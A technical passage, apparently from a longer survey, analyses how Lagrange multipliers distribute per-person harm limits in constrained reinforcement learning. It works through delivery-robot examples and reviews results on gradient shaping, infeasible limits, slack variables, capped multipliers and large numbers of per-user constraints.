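Two tenants in one house hear the same noise, so their harm gradients are identical. If both have a limit of 0.4, their multipliers have to add up to 0.12, but any split of that total meets the condition for a solution. Both multipliers receive the same updates, so the difference between them stays the same unless one reaches zero. If both start at zero, they end at 0.06 each. If tenant A's starts at 0.1 and tenant B's at zero, perhaps because monitoring of A began earlier, they end at 0.11 and 0.01.

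The split then depends on training history, not on the reward lost by protecting either tenant. Raising A's limit alone gains no reward, because B's limit still holds the noise at 0.4. Lowering either limit alone reduces reward by 0.12 per unit. Independent measurement errors also shift the difference between the multipliers, so weight can drift from one tenant to the other during training without any change in the policy.

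When the limits are unequal, only the tenant with the tighter limit ends up with a positive multiplier. If A's limit is 0.4 and B's is 0.5, the noise settles at 0.4, A's multiplier rises to 0.12, and B's falls to zero. The closer the limits are, the longer this takes. B's multiplier falls by 0.025 per time unit in this example, and it would fall a hundred times more slowly with limits of 0.400 and 0.401.

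Qu and Li avoid such ties by requiring that no constraint gradient be a linear combination of the others, which makes the multipliers unique. For upper limits, only the active constraints need to meet this requirement. Gokhale, Davydov and Bullo (2023), in *Contractivity of Distributed Optimization and Nash Seeking Dynamics*, drop the requirement for equality constraints. They show that everything except the undetermined part still converges, at a speed that depends on the smallest positive eigenvalue. The undetermined part therefore does not affect the policy as long as the gradients stay identical.

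The split between A's and B's multipliers starts to matter when their situations differ. If A moves out and A's multiplier made up nearly all of the combined total, B has almost no protection until B's own multiplier has grown. The same happens if the policy starts using a new route that bothers only B. A program that removes someone from the list could reduce the risk by transferring that person's multiplier to the people with the most similar harm gradients.

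### Dropping gradients that overlap or conflict

In *Gradient Shaping for Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023) deal with the overlap by leaving some gradients out of each policy update. They compare constraints in pairs, using the cosine similarity of their cost gradients. Two constraints are redundant if the cosine is above a chosen positive threshold, conflicting if below a chosen negative one, and independent if close to zero. The same pair can change category as the policy learns.

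Each update puts the constraints in random order and keeps the first. It then goes down the list and keeps every constraint that is neither redundant nor conflicting with those already kept. It picks one of the kept constraints at random and uses only that constraint's gradient, multiplied by the constraint's multiplier and by the share of constraints kept.

Yao and colleagues tested this on simulated robots that had to follow a circle or reach goals. In the tests with two costs, the first was for leaving the allowed area or hitting an obstacle, and the second was for driving too fast. These two tend to be redundant. A third cost, for driving too slowly, tends to conflict with the second. The comparison methods added up all the penalized gradients, used one at random, or used only the one for the cost with the largest violation. The table gives average rewards on the circle tasks over four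 learning algorithms with five runs each. The number in brackets is the highest cost divided by its limit, so anything above 1 is a violation.

| Task | Sum of all | One at random | Most violated | Gradient shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, two costs | 238 (1.03) | 279 (2.21) | 251 (1.16) | 250 (1.10) |
| Drone, two costs | 230 (0.84) | 425 (2.21) | 242 (0.84) | 367 (0.92) |
| Ball, three costs | 164 (1.68) | 696 (2.92) | 99 (1.81) | 293 (0.77) |
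| Car, three costs | 22 (2.94) | 213 (1.46) | 5 (2.73) | 197 (0.72) |

With three costs, gradient shaping was the only method that kept the average within the limits, and it earned far more reward than the plain sum. With two costs, the evidence for gradient shaping is weaker. On the ball task, it exceeded the limits slightly more than the plain sum did.

Yao and colleagues also made near-copies of the costs, with similar speed limits and boundaries. As the number of copies grew, the plain sum and the most-violated rule failed to produce safe policies, random choice earned high rewards but broke the limits, and gradient shaping worked about as well as before. They explain that random choice failed because it mostly picks the type of constraint with many copies and may overlook the others.

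They say that redundant and conflicting constraints are not a problem in principle, since the ordinary sum should still lead to the best policy. The problem arises during training. They explain that with redundant constraints, the agent overestimates the effort needed to stay safe. This fits the oscillator, in which overlapping multipliers rise together and overshoot. But they did not measure the multipliers' swings, so the match is only suggestive.

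### What it means to drop a person

When each constraint represents a person, gradient shaping determines whose harm the policy is updated to reduce in each round. Because the order is random, nobody is left out permanently, and the multiplier of someone who is often left out keeps rising while their harm exceeds their limit. But the effect differs greatly from person to person.

Suppose 99 neighbours have nearly identical gradients and one person lives elsewhere. If that person's gradient is independent of the neighbours', every update keeps two gradients, one from a neighbour and one from the lone person, so the lone person gets a turn in half of all updates. Choosing among all 100 people at random would give them a turn in one update in 100. If the lone person's gradient conflicts with the neighbours', the update keeps only whichever comes first in the random order, so the lone person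 again gets one update in 100. The method therefore helps an isolated person only when protecting them does not make the majority worse off.

Dropping a seemingly redundant gradient can leave one neighbour exposed, even though protecting one also helps protect the next. If their harm gradients have a cosine of 0.9, the angle between them is about 26 degrees, so a policy change that leaves one neighbour's harm unchanged can still raise the other's at 44% of the fastest possible rate.

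Second, the cosine measures whether two people's harms move together, not how much protection each person needs. Suppose all 100 people have nearly the same gradient, but one has a much tighter limit, so that only that person's multiplier is above zero at the solution. The published method doesn't give this person priority, so their gradient survives only if it comes first, which happens in one update in 100, and it then has a weight of 1/100. In the other 99 updates, the surviving gradient belongs to somebody with a multiplier of zero, and the policy gets no penalty. On average, the person's penalty has a ten-thousandth of its usual strength, so their multiplier has to grow 10,000 times as large to compensate. The effect is small with two or three costs on a robot. Removing people with zero multipliers before comparing gradients would largely fix the problem, and so would always keeping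 the most endangered member of each group.

The convergence theorem helps little here. It bounds the average squared length of the shaped constraint gradient, and the bound grows by G² for every constraint that an update drops, where G is the maximum length of any single cost gradient. If an update drops the constraints of 99 out of 100 people, the bound is so loose that it is almost uninformative. The theorem also doesn't cover the reward or guarantee that anyone's limit holds.

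### Untangling the gradients and keeping every limit

LOCU, Lim and Yoo's method, keeps the limits and removes the overlap from the calculation. In each round, it computes a separate gradient for the reward and for each cost, adjusted for how strongly each parameter affects the agent's actions. It then replaces these gradients with perpendicular directions that span the same space. Within that space, it looks for the short step that gains the most reward while keeping every estimated cost under its limit. If some costs are already over their limits, it looks for a step that lowers all of them without pushing any other cost over its limit.

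LOCU also groups nearly parallel gradients, but only to choose the directions. The tightest or most violated constraint represents each group, and every other limit in the group still applies to the step. LOCU ignores constraints whose limits no step of the permitted length could reach, which is harmless. It also ignores constraints whose gradients are almost zero, and this could matter for people. Someone may be far above their limit while small policy changes make almost no difference to their harm. LOCU solves for the weights from scratch in every round, so it has no multiplier that would keep rising until the policy made a larger change.

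Treating everyone symmetrically also has the practical benefit that the result doesn't depend on the order of the constraints. Gram–Schmidt, the classical way to make directions perpendicular, processes them one at a time, so errors in the early ones carry over to the later ones. Lim and Yoo compared it with LOCU's symmetric method on nine constraints, with noise added to the agent's observations. Gram–Schmidt did better when the loosest constraints came last, and worse when the order was reversed or random. If each person had their own limit, Gram–Schmidt would make each person's share of the estimation error depend partly on their place in the order.

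### PID control with several costs

The same paper has the most direct tests of PID-controlled multipliers with several costs on one policy. On the circle tasks with only two costs, Lagrangian PPO was unstable both with and without gradient shaping, and the trained agents did not follow the circle reliably. Lim and Yoo left both versions out of their later comparisons. Yao and colleagues had better results on the same kind of task, where their version of PPO with gradient shaping earned good rewards and stayed close to the limits. Lim and Yoo say they kept the earlier team's multiplier rules, so the difference may come from other settings. This suggests that success with several multipliers depends heavily on tuning.

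Lim and Yoo then tried 30 combinations of PID gains on the ball task with three costs, using gradient shaping and five runs per combination. The proportional gain was 0.25 or 1, the integral gain ranged from 10⁻⁴ to 1, and the derivative gain ranged from 0.01 to 1. The costs stayed fairly steady near their limits only within a narrow range of settings, such as those with an integral gain of 10⁻³. They conclude that PID control may be less robust when several constraints share a policy than when there is only one constraint.

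Two details make this result less certain. Each curve averages over all the other gains, so the curve for one integral gain combines 30 runs, and the average could hide a good combination among bad ones. The formula in the paper adds the three PID terms to the old multiplier, whereas the usual method replaces the old multiplier with their sum. If the program did this too, the "proportional" gain would act as an integral gain and the integral term would accumulate twice, which is much harder to stabilize. The printed formula may be a mistake, since the program came from the earlier team's code.

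Overlap alone probably doesn't explain the narrow range. With three gradients of equal length, the largest possible eigenvalue is 3, which lowers the damping ratio by a factor of at most about 1.7. Gradients of very different lengths could have a larger effect. For 100 neighbours whose gradients have a pairwise cosine of 0.9, the factor is about 9.5. If gains are hard to tune for three constraints, gains shared across a whole road would probably be harder to tune.

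### Six costs on a walking robot

In the hardest test, a simulated two-legged robot had six costs, for balance, height, foot timing, speed, contact with hazards and energy use. At the start, its tilt and height costs were about 30 times their limits. A rival method that solves for the constraint weights directly, without first making the gradients perpendicular, put large weights on constraints it could hardly improve and almost none on those that most needed correction. A more precise solver helped only partly, though it reported trouble in only 2 of about 24,900 updates. When Lim and Yoo gave that solver LOCU's perpendicular directions, the results came closest to LOCU's own. This is good evidence that the geometry of the gradients, not the numerical software, caused the problem.

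A similar problem could arise with people. If the policy hardly affects someone, the gradient of their harm is very small, so even a large weight on that harm changes the policy little. A method that computes the weights without accounting for gradient size could put much of the weight on that person while the policy still harms others.

A further test added two looser copies of each of the six cost constraints, which brought the total to 18 without changing which policies were allowed. LOCU still met every limit at the end of training and earned about the same reward. By then, an average of 4.9 constraints could affect a given step, and 2.8 directions were enough to represent them. The constraints for a group of neighbours might well reduce to a few directions too, which would make separate limits for many people much easier to handle. But Lim and Yoo created the overlap by copying the costs,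 and 18 real people would be harmed in more varied ways.

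## Limits that cannot all be met

Most of the guarantees so far assume the Slater condition, which requires that some policy stay strictly below every limit. Jeong and colleagues' analysis of phone users' and base stations' budgets assumes it too. When people choose their limits separately, it may not be known whether any policy can meet them all.

Suppose roadworks close the delivery robot's detour on 60% of trips. At least 60% of trips must then pass one of the two households, so a + b ≥ 0.6. The limits of 0.3 and 0.2 allow a total of only 0.5, so the robot can meet either limit alone but not both.

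### Multipliers that never stop growing

With a step size of 1, dual ascent adds a − 0.3 to household A's multiplier and b − 0.2 to household B's in each round. Whatever the robot does, the two changes sum to at least 0.1, and clipping the multipliers at zero can only increase the sum. After 1,000 rounds, the multipliers total at least 100. If the program divides the gradient by 1 + Σλ_i, the reward then gets less than 1% of the weight.

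The dual function shows why there is no resting point. At multipliers of 4 + t and 3 + t, the robot takes the detour whenever it is open and loses t on every other trip, so

g = −0.6t + 0.3(4 + t) + 0.2(3 + t) = 1.8 − 0.1t.

This falls forever as t grows. Paternain and colleagues note that the dual value of any infeasible problem is minus infinity.

The robot keeps switching between the two routes only if their net values stay close, which requires A's multiplier to stay about 1 above B's. Both multipliers therefore grow at the same rate, 0.05 per round, and the long-run average harms are 0.35 for A and 0.25 for B. The excess harm is split evenly because the step sizes are equal, so a setting that looks purely technical determines how the excess is divided. If A's multiplier had twice the step size of B's, A would bear a third of the excess and B two-thirds.

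Temporary infeasibility also has lasting effects. If the roadworks continue for 1,000 rounds after the multipliers have reached 4 and 3, the multipliers rise to about 54 and 53. Once the detour reopens, the robot takes it on every trip for about 167 rounds and doesn't pass B again for about 250 rounds.

Ding, Huan and Ribeiro (2024), in *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, show the reward losing its influence. They used a larger version of the earlier task with two monitored regions and a home, and set the minimum times too high to meet. A standard method produced a policy that neglected the home, the only region that earned reward.

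### How one unattainable limit affects other people

Suppose the trucks on the nearby road add 0.35 to household A's measured disturbance. A's limit of 0.3 then cannot be met, even if the robot never passes. Suppose also that B's limit is 0.4, which the robot could easily meet by making 20% of its trips past A and 40% past B.

Dual ascent doesn't find this policy. A's multiplier rises in every round, which shifts trips from A to B until B's multiplier grows just as fast. On average, 7.5% of trips pass A and 52.5% pass B. Both households end up 0.125 above their limits, even though only B's limit was attainable.

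People who live elsewhere can lose protection too. In this example, the two multipliers total about 250 after 1,000 rounds. Suppose a third person's correct multiplier is 3. Their harm would have 75% of the weight in the rescaled gradient if it were combined only with the reward, but the two large multipliers reduce that to about 1%. The balance between their harm and the reward is still correct, but the policy responds to both about 60 times more slowly. Without the rescaling, the large multipliers can destabilize training, as Roy and colleagues found when they gave an agent an impossible limit.

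### Infeasible limits or slow training

*Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) gives each state its own multiplier and uses the multiplier's size to judge whether the constraint can be met in that state. If a multiplier grows toward infinity, no policy can satisfy the constraint there. But a real training run is finite, so every multiplier in it is finite too.

Multipliers can also grow because the agent hasn't learned the task yet. *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019) sets a minimum on task success, which an untrained agent almost never meets, so the multiplier grows until the agent learns to succeed. The multiplier on a harm limit can grow for the same reason if the agent must learn a skill to avoid harm, such as steering around people.

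A multiplier's growth rate is a better sign of infeasible limits than its size. Under dual ascent, growth slows as the violation shrinks if training is just slow, but if the limits cannot all be met, at least one multiplier keeps growing at a steady average rate. The average has to cover several full oscillations, and a steady rate is weak evidence of infeasibility while the policy is still improving.

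A proven bound on the multipliers offers another check, but a weak one. *A Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Long-Term Constraints* (2023) shows that if one policy meets all m limits with a sufficient margin ρ, then with high probability the algorithm's multipliers never total more than 20mL²/ρ², where L is the episode length. For two limits, one-step episodes and a margin of 0.2, the bound is 1,000, while the correct multipliers total 7. If the total of the robot's multipliers rose by 0.1 per round, it could take 10,000 rounds to reach the bound.

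The growing multipliers can help show that the limits conflict. In the roadworks example they end up almost equal, so we can give each household's harm a weight of one half and train a policy only to minimize the weighted harm. The lowest possible weighted harm is 0.3, but any policy that met both limits would have a weighted harm of at most 0.25, so no such policy exists. With a neural network, this argument is convincing only if training found the minimum. A result above 0.25 may instead mean that the network is too small or the training too short.

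A multiplier's growth doesn't show whose limit makes the problem infeasible. In the truck example, B's multiplier grows as fast as A's, but only removing A's limit makes the problem feasible. Retraining with one limit removed at a time would show this, but it would take a lot of computation if there are many people.

### Slack with a quadratic price

Slack variables let the program exceed a limit at a price. Person i's limit becomes d_i + u_i, where the slack u_i ≥ 0 is something training chooses, and the objective loses (κ/2)u_i² for each person. The designer sets κ. The Lagrangian is now

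R − Σ_i λ_i(J_i − d_i) + Σ_i (λ_i u_i − (κ/2)u_i²).

For fixed multipliers, the last sum is largest at u_i = λ_i/κ. Substituting this value gives

R − Σ_i λ_i(J_i − d_i) + Σ_i λ_i²/(2κ).

The slack no longer appears, and the function that the multipliers minimize has an added quadratic term. Ramirez, Hounie and colleagues (2025) prove this equivalence in *Feasible Learning* for a model that minimizes and multipliers that maximize, so they subtract ‖λ‖²/(2κ), where ‖λ‖² is the sum of the squared multipliers. The update is therefore the regularized one described earlier, with μ = 1/κ. It shrinks the old multiplier by a fraction η/κ in each round, so the multiplier stops growing once it reaches κ times the violation.

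With κ = 100 and the detour open on 40% of trips, the robot maximizes

4a + 3b − 50(a − 0.3)² − 50(b − 0.2)², subject to a + b ≥ 0.6.

Substituting b = 0.6 − a and setting the slope to zero gives 71 = 200a, so a = 0.355 and b = 0.245. The multipliers settle at 5.5 and 4.5 instead of growing without bound.

The penalty weight κ has to suit the problem. With κ = 10, the penalty for exceeding the limits is so small that the robot never takes the detour, and the harms are 0.6 and 0.4. With κ = 10,000, the harms are close to 0.35 and 0.25, but the multipliers total 1,000, so the reward again has almost no influence.

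Slack also lets harm exceed the original limits when those limits can be met. With the detour always open, κ = 100 gives the same bias as μ = 0.01 did earlier, with a = 0.34 and b = 0.23, because the penalty for a small excess of harm is much smaller than the benefit of the time it saves. The robot saves 2.05 minutes per trip instead of 1.8, and both households bear more harm than they agreed to.

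The method in *Resilient Constrained Learning* (Hounie, Ribeiro and Chamon, 2023) is designed to relax limits more when they reduce task performance more, even if a model could meet them. It relaxes each limit until the marginal penalty for more slack equals the limit's multiplier. This makes sense if the limits were guesses, but difficulty is a poor reason to relax a limit that was promised to a person.

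A similar problem arises in wireless networks when each user is guaranteed a minimum average data rate, which may be impossible to provide to everyone. Naderi Alizadeh, Eisen and Ribeiro (2022), in *Learning Resilient Radio Resource Management Policies with Graph Neural Networks*, trained a system to choose transmission power and which users to serve under such guarantees, in simulated networks of 40 to 100 users. Slack with a quadratic penalty lowered the minimum mainly for users with a weak signal or strong interference. The method balanced the average rate and the rate of the worst-served 5% better than the baselines did. Naderi Alizadeh and colleagues also suggest allowing negative slack where conditions are good, which would tighten the guarantee. With harm limits, this could restore some pressure to reduce harm below the limit.

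### Feasible Learning with and without slack

Ramirez and colleagues removed the task objective. Their method sets a maximum loss for every training example and accepts any model that meets all the limits. Each example has its own multiplier, which starts at zero. The program updates the multipliers before the model, because otherwise the first model update would have no effect.

When the limits are feasible and there is no task objective, the best slack is zero under any positive penalty on slack, because the model gains nothing from exceeding a limit. This result doesn't carry over to the robot, because it can save 4 minutes by passing household A.

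In the main test of slack, a network estimated people's ages from 4,438 photographs. The limit on each squared error was zero, which the network could not meet for every photograph because some appeared twice with different ages. The table gives averages over five runs, with ages rescaled to have a variance of 1.

| Method | Average training error | Largest training error | Average test error |
|---|---|---|---|
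| Ordinary training on the average error | 0.026 | 0.37 | 0.417 |
| Limits without slack | 0.083 | 0.87 | 0.474 |
| Slack, κ = 1 | 0.050 | 0.66 | 0.442 |
| Slack, κ = 0.1 | 0.048 | 0.51 | 0.444 |
| Slack, κ = 0.01 | 0.017 | 0.46 | 0.420 |
| Slack, κ = 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.30 | 0.379 |
| Slack, κ = 0.0001 | 0.064 | 2.58 | 0.368 |

Without slack, even the largest training error was more than twice that of ordinary training, although the method is designed to control large errors. Ramirez and colleagues attribute this to multipliers that grew indefinitely. The best setting, κ = 0.001, cut the average training error to less than a tenth of what it was without slack.

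The failure without slack is less certain than the table suggests. Another table in the same paper reverses the order, with an average training error of 0.026 for the version without slack and 0.060 for ordinary training. The result for κ = 0.001 is the same in both tables and better than both alternatives. But the paper lists a multiplier step size of 0.001 for this task, so η/κ is 1, and if the program follows the update formula exactly, each update erases the old multiplier. The low error at the best setting may therefore depend little on past violations.

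A multiplier without memory amounts to a fixed penalty on squared violations. The two have the same solutions in theory but can train very differently. In an image-classification test with feasible or nearly feasible limits, test accuracy was 87% with the fixed penalty and 93% with multipliers, with or without slack. Ramirez and colleagues suspect that squaring the losses made the gradients too large or too small.

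They also fine-tuned the language model Llama 3.1 8B on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, with slack and one limit per pair. Compared with ordinary training, the largest test loss fell from 3.4 to 2.7, while the average rose from 0.395 to 0.424. They did not test a version without slack, so the result is better evidence for individual limits than for slack.

### Capped multipliers

A simpler remedy is to cap each multiplier at γ, as *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* does after every update. This is equivalent to allowing slack u_i with a linear penalty γu_i instead of a quadratic one. The slack terms in the Lagrangian are then (λ_i − γ)u_i. If λ_i exceeded γ, unlimited slack would make the Lagrangian infinite, so the multipliers, which are chosen to minimize it, stay at or below γ. Boero, Hounie and colleagues (2026) prove this equivalence in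 *Everywhere Learning* for models with a separate loss limit at every data point.

Capping a multiplier changes nothing at the optimum if the cap is above the value needed there. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) proves a version of this for a convex problem with a single constraint, where any fixed penalty rate on the excess gives the right solutions if it is higher than the correct multiplier. *From Self-Play RL to Constrained Control* (2026) relies on the same principle in a motion planner that must stay on the road and away from other agents. The planner rescales its other costs to keep the multipliers small, so a fixed penalty rate on violations stays above them in practice. It then breaks a constraint only when it cannot meet them all, such as just before a crash.

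For the robot with an open detour, capping the multipliers at 10 leaves the harms to A and B at 0.3 and 0.2. Enforcing A's limit takes a multiplier of 4, so with a cap of 3.5 the route past A always beats the detour by at least half a minute after the penalty, and the robot never takes the detour. B's multiplier settles at 2.5, below the cap, and keeps B's harm at 0.2. All the other trips pass A, whose harm rises to 0.8. Lowering the cap slightly below the multiplier that one person's limit requires can therefore remove most of that person's protection and leave everyone else's intact.

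This concentration is an advantage when the limits come from noisy data. Boero and colleagues fitted a curve to noisy points, with a limit on the error at each point. Capping the multipliers at 1.3 relaxed the limit at a small fraction of the points and produced a smoother curve that predicted new data better. Their bound on the error from using a finite sample also shrinks as the cap falls. With one harm limit per person, though, a cap would allow a few people to be harmed beyond their limits.

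### Dividing the unavoidable harm

During the roadworks, someone has to bear at least 0.1 more than the limits allow. The table shows how different rules divide it.

| Rule | A's harm (limit 0.3) | B's harm (limit 0.2) | Minutes saved per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual ascent, long-run average | 0.350 | 0.250 | 2.15 |
| Quadratic price, κ = 100 for both | 0.355 | 0.245 | 2.16 |
| Quadratic price, κ = 100 for A and 200 for B | 0.370 | 0.230 | 2.17 |
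| Cap of 10 for both | 0.400 | 0.200 | 2.20 |
| Cap of 12 for A and 10 for B | 0.300 | 0.300 | 2.10 |
| Both limits raised by a fifth | 0.360 | 0.240 | 2.16 |

A quadratic penalty gets steeper as one person's excess grows, so it spreads the excess across people. A capped multiplier penalizes every unit of excess at the same rate, so the whole excess goes to whoever's harm brings the largest benefit after subtracting the penalty. With equal caps, that is household A, because the route past it saves one minute more than the route past B. Raising A's cap by more than 1 moves the entire excess to B.

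The robot's saving differs by only 0.1 minutes between the best and worst rows, while A's harm varies by a third and B's by half. Time saved is therefore little reason to prefer one division of harm over another, and the choice is mainly about fairness.

Loosening the limits can favour the majority even when the penalty for doing so is quadratic. Hounie and colleagues tested such a penalty in federated learning, where many clients, such as phones or hospitals, train a shared model without pooling their data. Each client's loss could exceed the average by only a small amount. Clients with more examples of rare classes got more slack, meaning a looser limit. The researchers then ranked the clients by accuracy, with and without slack, and compared those at the same rank. With slack, accuracy was higher at 77% to 94% of the ranks, depending on the dataset and how unevenly it was divided. The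 largest gain in each setting was between 1.5 and 4.8 percentage points, but the largest loss was between 9 and 23. Separate harm limits are meant to prevent this pattern of small gains for many clients and large losses for a few.

In all these methods, the designer decides who bears the excess by setting the penalties, the caps or the step sizes. The affected people may never learn that their limits have changed. A designer who uses slack could at least publish each person's u_i, since that person's actual limit is d_i + u_i.

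The alternative is to stop training and ask the households what they would accept. Each could accept a fifth more harm, or A could accept 0.4 in return for compensation. The designer could also offer to cancel a sixth of the trips scheduled when the detour is closed. This would cancel a tenth of all trips and reduce the harm per scheduled trip to 0.5, within the original limits. Training cannot find this solution by adjusting the multipliers unless the policy can cancel trips.

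New limits should add up to slightly more than 0.6. If they add up to exactly 0.6, some policy meets both limits, but no policy stays strictly below both, so the Slater condition fails. Multipliers of 4 + t and 3 + t are then equally good for every t ≥ 0, and nothing lowers them if they overshoot. Limits of 0.37 and 0.25 would leave each household a margin of 0.01.

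## Keeping track of hundreds or thousands of multipliers

A road with a thousand households needs a thousand multipliers. Storing them takes only 4 kilobytes at four bytes each, but keeping them all up to date and training a policy that responds correctly to every one is harder. Someone who moves in after training has no multiplier. Much of the relevant evidence comes from simulated wireless networks of up to 400 users, where each user has a guaranteed minimum data rate instead of a maximum harm.

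### A minimum data rate for every user

*State-Augmented Learnable Algorithms for Resource Management in Wireless Networks* (NaderiAlizadeh, Eisen and Ribeiro, 2022) simulates networks of 20 to 200 users. Each user is a transmitter paired with a receiver 10 to 50 metres away. At every time step, the policy sets each transmitter's power. More power speeds up that user's connection but interferes with the others. The objective is to maximize the sum of all data rates, and each user's average rate must reach 0.6 bits per second per hertz of bandwidth.

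The policy takes the multipliers as input, as the patrol robots' policy described earlier does. It is a graph neural network, which treats the users as points in a graph and the interference between them as links. Each point receives its user's multiplier, exchanges information with its neighbours and outputs a power level. Every point applies the same learned formula, so the network has the same number of parameters for 20 users as for 200, and the multiplier is the only number the system stores separately for each user. Once the system is in use, it updates each multiplier by dual ascent every five steps.

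In one test, the policy was trained and run on the same network of 50 users, and all 50 got their minimum rate. None of the three comparison methods, which included ordinary primal-dual training, achieved this. On new networks of up to 200 users, the worst-served users did much better than under the comparison methods, while the average rate was slightly lower. A policy trained on 50 users gave similar rates in networks of 200 with the same density to one trained on 200.

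However, the reported minimum excludes the lowest 1% of rates as outliers. In a network of 200 users, this leaves out the two people with the lowest rates, whom separate limits are meant to protect.

The number of users also enters the earlier bound on lost reward, which NaderiAlizadeh and colleagues write as

cηG²/2,

plus a term for the policy's own errors. Here c is the number of limits and G is the largest possible violation of any one limit. In a wireless network the total data rate grows with the number of users too, so the loss per user need not grow. A delivery robot doesn't save more time because more households have limits, so its step size would have to shrink in proportion to their number.

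### Predicting where the multipliers should start

The system above starts every multiplier at zero, so poorly served users must wait for theirs to grow. Uslu, NaderiAlizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Fast State-Augmented Learning for Wireless Resource Allocation with Dual Variable Regression*, used 100 users, a minimum rate of 1.0, a step size of 0.2 and an update every 50 milliseconds. The multiplier of a user who gets no service rises by 0.2 per update, so it takes at least ten updates, or half a second, to reach 2. That delay hardly matters to a phone user, but a robot that updates its multipliers once a day would take at least ten days.

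To fix this, they trained a second neural network to predict good starting values for the multipliers. After training the policy, they ran it on each wireless network in the training set, with the multipliers updating as usual, and averaged each user's multiplier over the run. The second neural network learned to predict these averages from the layout of the users and the rate each would get if everyone transmitted at full power. Users with low rates under that condition tend to need high multipliers.

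With predicted starting values, the worst-served users came close to their minimum rate in roughly half the time. *A State-Augmented Approach for Learning Optimal Resource Management Decisions in Wireless Networks* (Uslu, NaderiAlizadeh and colleagues, 2022) had already tested a similar method with 12 users. It minimized squared prediction errors, whereas the 2025 version minimizes absolute errors. Most users need a multiplier near zero and a few need a large one, and the researchers found that minimizing absolute errors put more emphasis on predicting the large ones accurately.

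A bound in the 2025 work shows why the starting point matters more when many people need protection. After K updates, the dual function at the expected average multipliers is above its minimum by at most

ηS²/2 + |λ_start − λ*|² / (2ηK),

where λ* is the list of correct multipliers and S bounds the size of the whole list of violations. The second term adds up the squared starting errors of all users. Suppose 10 of the 100 users need a multiplier of 2 and the others need none. With η = 0.2 and 40 updates, starting from zero contributes 40/16 = 2.5 to the bound. Predictions that are off by 0.5 for each of those 10 users, and correct for the rest, contribute only 0.16.

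Sharing the prediction network weakens users' protection only slightly. If the network predicts too low a multiplier for an unusual user, that user's own multiplier starts too low, and training then corrects it. This delays the user's protection, as starting all multipliers at zero does for everyone.

### Users whose multipliers never settle

Multipliers can still need further updates after a good prediction. Uslu and colleagues plotted one user whose multiplier never converged and whose transmitter kept alternating between high and low power. In another example, two neighbouring transmitters interfered so strongly that they took turns. Both users still met their minimum on average.

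The team then tried three fixed alternatives to this behaviour. They froze the multipliers at the best values from the run, froze them at their averages, or held each transmitter at its average power. Continuing the updates served users better than any of these. NaderiAlizadeh and colleagues likewise found that stopping the updates partway through a 500-step run left more users below their minimum.

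In the 2025 tests, update steps between 0.05 and 0.25 worked best. Larger steps reduced the total data rate and generally left users below their minimum in more of the five-step windows, while very small steps protected the worst-served users too slowly. The advantage of predicted starting values disappeared as the steps got larger, because large steps reach the right level quickly from any starting value.

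These results apply only partly to harm. A phone user who receives nothing in one window and twice as much in the next has lost little, but later restraint may not undo an injury. Harm limits are also often easier to meet together than service guarantees, because a parked delivery robot usually harms nobody, while turning off every transmitter breaks every guarantee.

Service guarantees have two advantages over harm limits. Receivers can measure their data rates at every step, while harm to a person may go unreported for weeks. The reward also consists of the users' data rates, so training favors serving most users even when their multipliers are zero, but a household whose multiplier is zero has no comparable protection.

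### Interruption budgets for twenty users

A cap on interruptions is closer to a harm limit than a minimum data rate is. In the mobile network of Jeong and colleagues, each of 20 users may switch base stations on at most 1.5% of the time steps, and each of three base stations has an energy budget. The program stores one multiplier per budget. The users share one policy network, and the base stations share another.

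For each budget, the team proves that the violation averaged over K training episodes is at most μ_max/(β√K), where β sets the multiplier step size and

μ_max = √((μ̄ + βc)² + β²c²), with c = √(B c_E² + U c_H²).

B and U are the numbers of base stations and users, and c_E and c_H are the largest possible violations of an energy budget and a switching budget. μ̄ is the usual Slater bound on the multipliers, with an allowance for imperfect training. When there are many users, c grows like √U, so the guarantee for each user weakens at the same rate. Keeping the guarantee the same for 100 times as many users takes about 100 times as many episodes.

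The bound is far too loose to protect anyone in practice. Whatever the value of β, it is at least √2 c/√K. If a user could switch at every step, c_H is about 1 and c is about 4.4 for 20 users. After 70 episodes, the number most of the multiplier methods used, the bound allows an average of 0.74 switches per step above a budget of 0.015. Bringing the bound down to 0.015 would take about 170,000 episodes, because the proof allows for every user being far over budget at once. The bound also applies to the signed total, so episodes under budget can cancel episodes over it.

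The experiments show a different problem with large numbers of limits. When the researchers switched off the rule that blocks budget-breaking actions, at least 96% of runs broke some budget under every trained method. A multiplier holds a person's average harm at the limit when that limit is active, so their harm may exceed it in about half of all runs. With five such people and independent outcomes, 97% of runs would exceed at least one person's limit. A thousand separate limits on averages therefore do not come close to guaranteeing that everyone's harm stays within their limit in a given run.

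The multipliers also stay fixed within an episode. In one version, users spent their switching allowance too fast for the first 8,000 of 10,000 steps. The alternative was a virtual queue, a running total that updates at every step:

G_u ← max(0, G_u + switch − allowance per step).

This is dual ascent within the episode, with a step size of 1. After roughly the first 1,000 steps, it kept switching close to the allowance. The queue methods also trained for 10 episodes instead of 70.

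The evidence about the users' own multipliers is limited. In another version, these multipliers stayed near zero on average, so the switching budgets had little influence on the policy. The team's largest test, with 60 users and nine base stations, used queues instead of multipliers and a switching budget more than four times as large.

### One multiplier per training example

Fine-tuning language models involves far more limits. In *Every Sample Counts*, Hounie and colleagues gave each training example its own loss limit and multiplier, using an augmented Lagrangian with the same penalty strength for all examples. Their largest task had 50,000 training queries. That many multipliers take up about 200 kilobytes at four bytes each, far less than the model.

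Updating the multipliers is the harder part, because each batch updates only those for the examples it contains. If each batch holds 100 of 50,000 examples, the model changes about 500 times between two updates of the same multiplier. The quadratic penalty helps because it depends on the example's current violation, even when the multiplier is out of date. The researchers found that the augmented version, which includes this penalty, worked better than an ordinary Lagrangian.

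The experiments covered three tasks. In re-ranking, a search model had to score the right passage above the wrong ones by a set margin while favouring short passages. In tool calling, a model had to choose correctly between answering, asking a question, calling a tool and reporting that the right tool is missing. In the safety task, a model had to refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. The table shows the average loss on the worst 5% of test cases, with the average value of the main objective in brackets. Lower is better for both.

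| Task | Fixed penalty | One limit on the average | One limit per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-ranking | 105 (33) | 120 (42) | 2.4 (8.2) |
| Tool calling | 16 (8.2) | 18 (7) | 9.4 (7.5) |
| Safety | 0.32 (1.9) | 0.31 (0.38) | 0.09 (0.19) |

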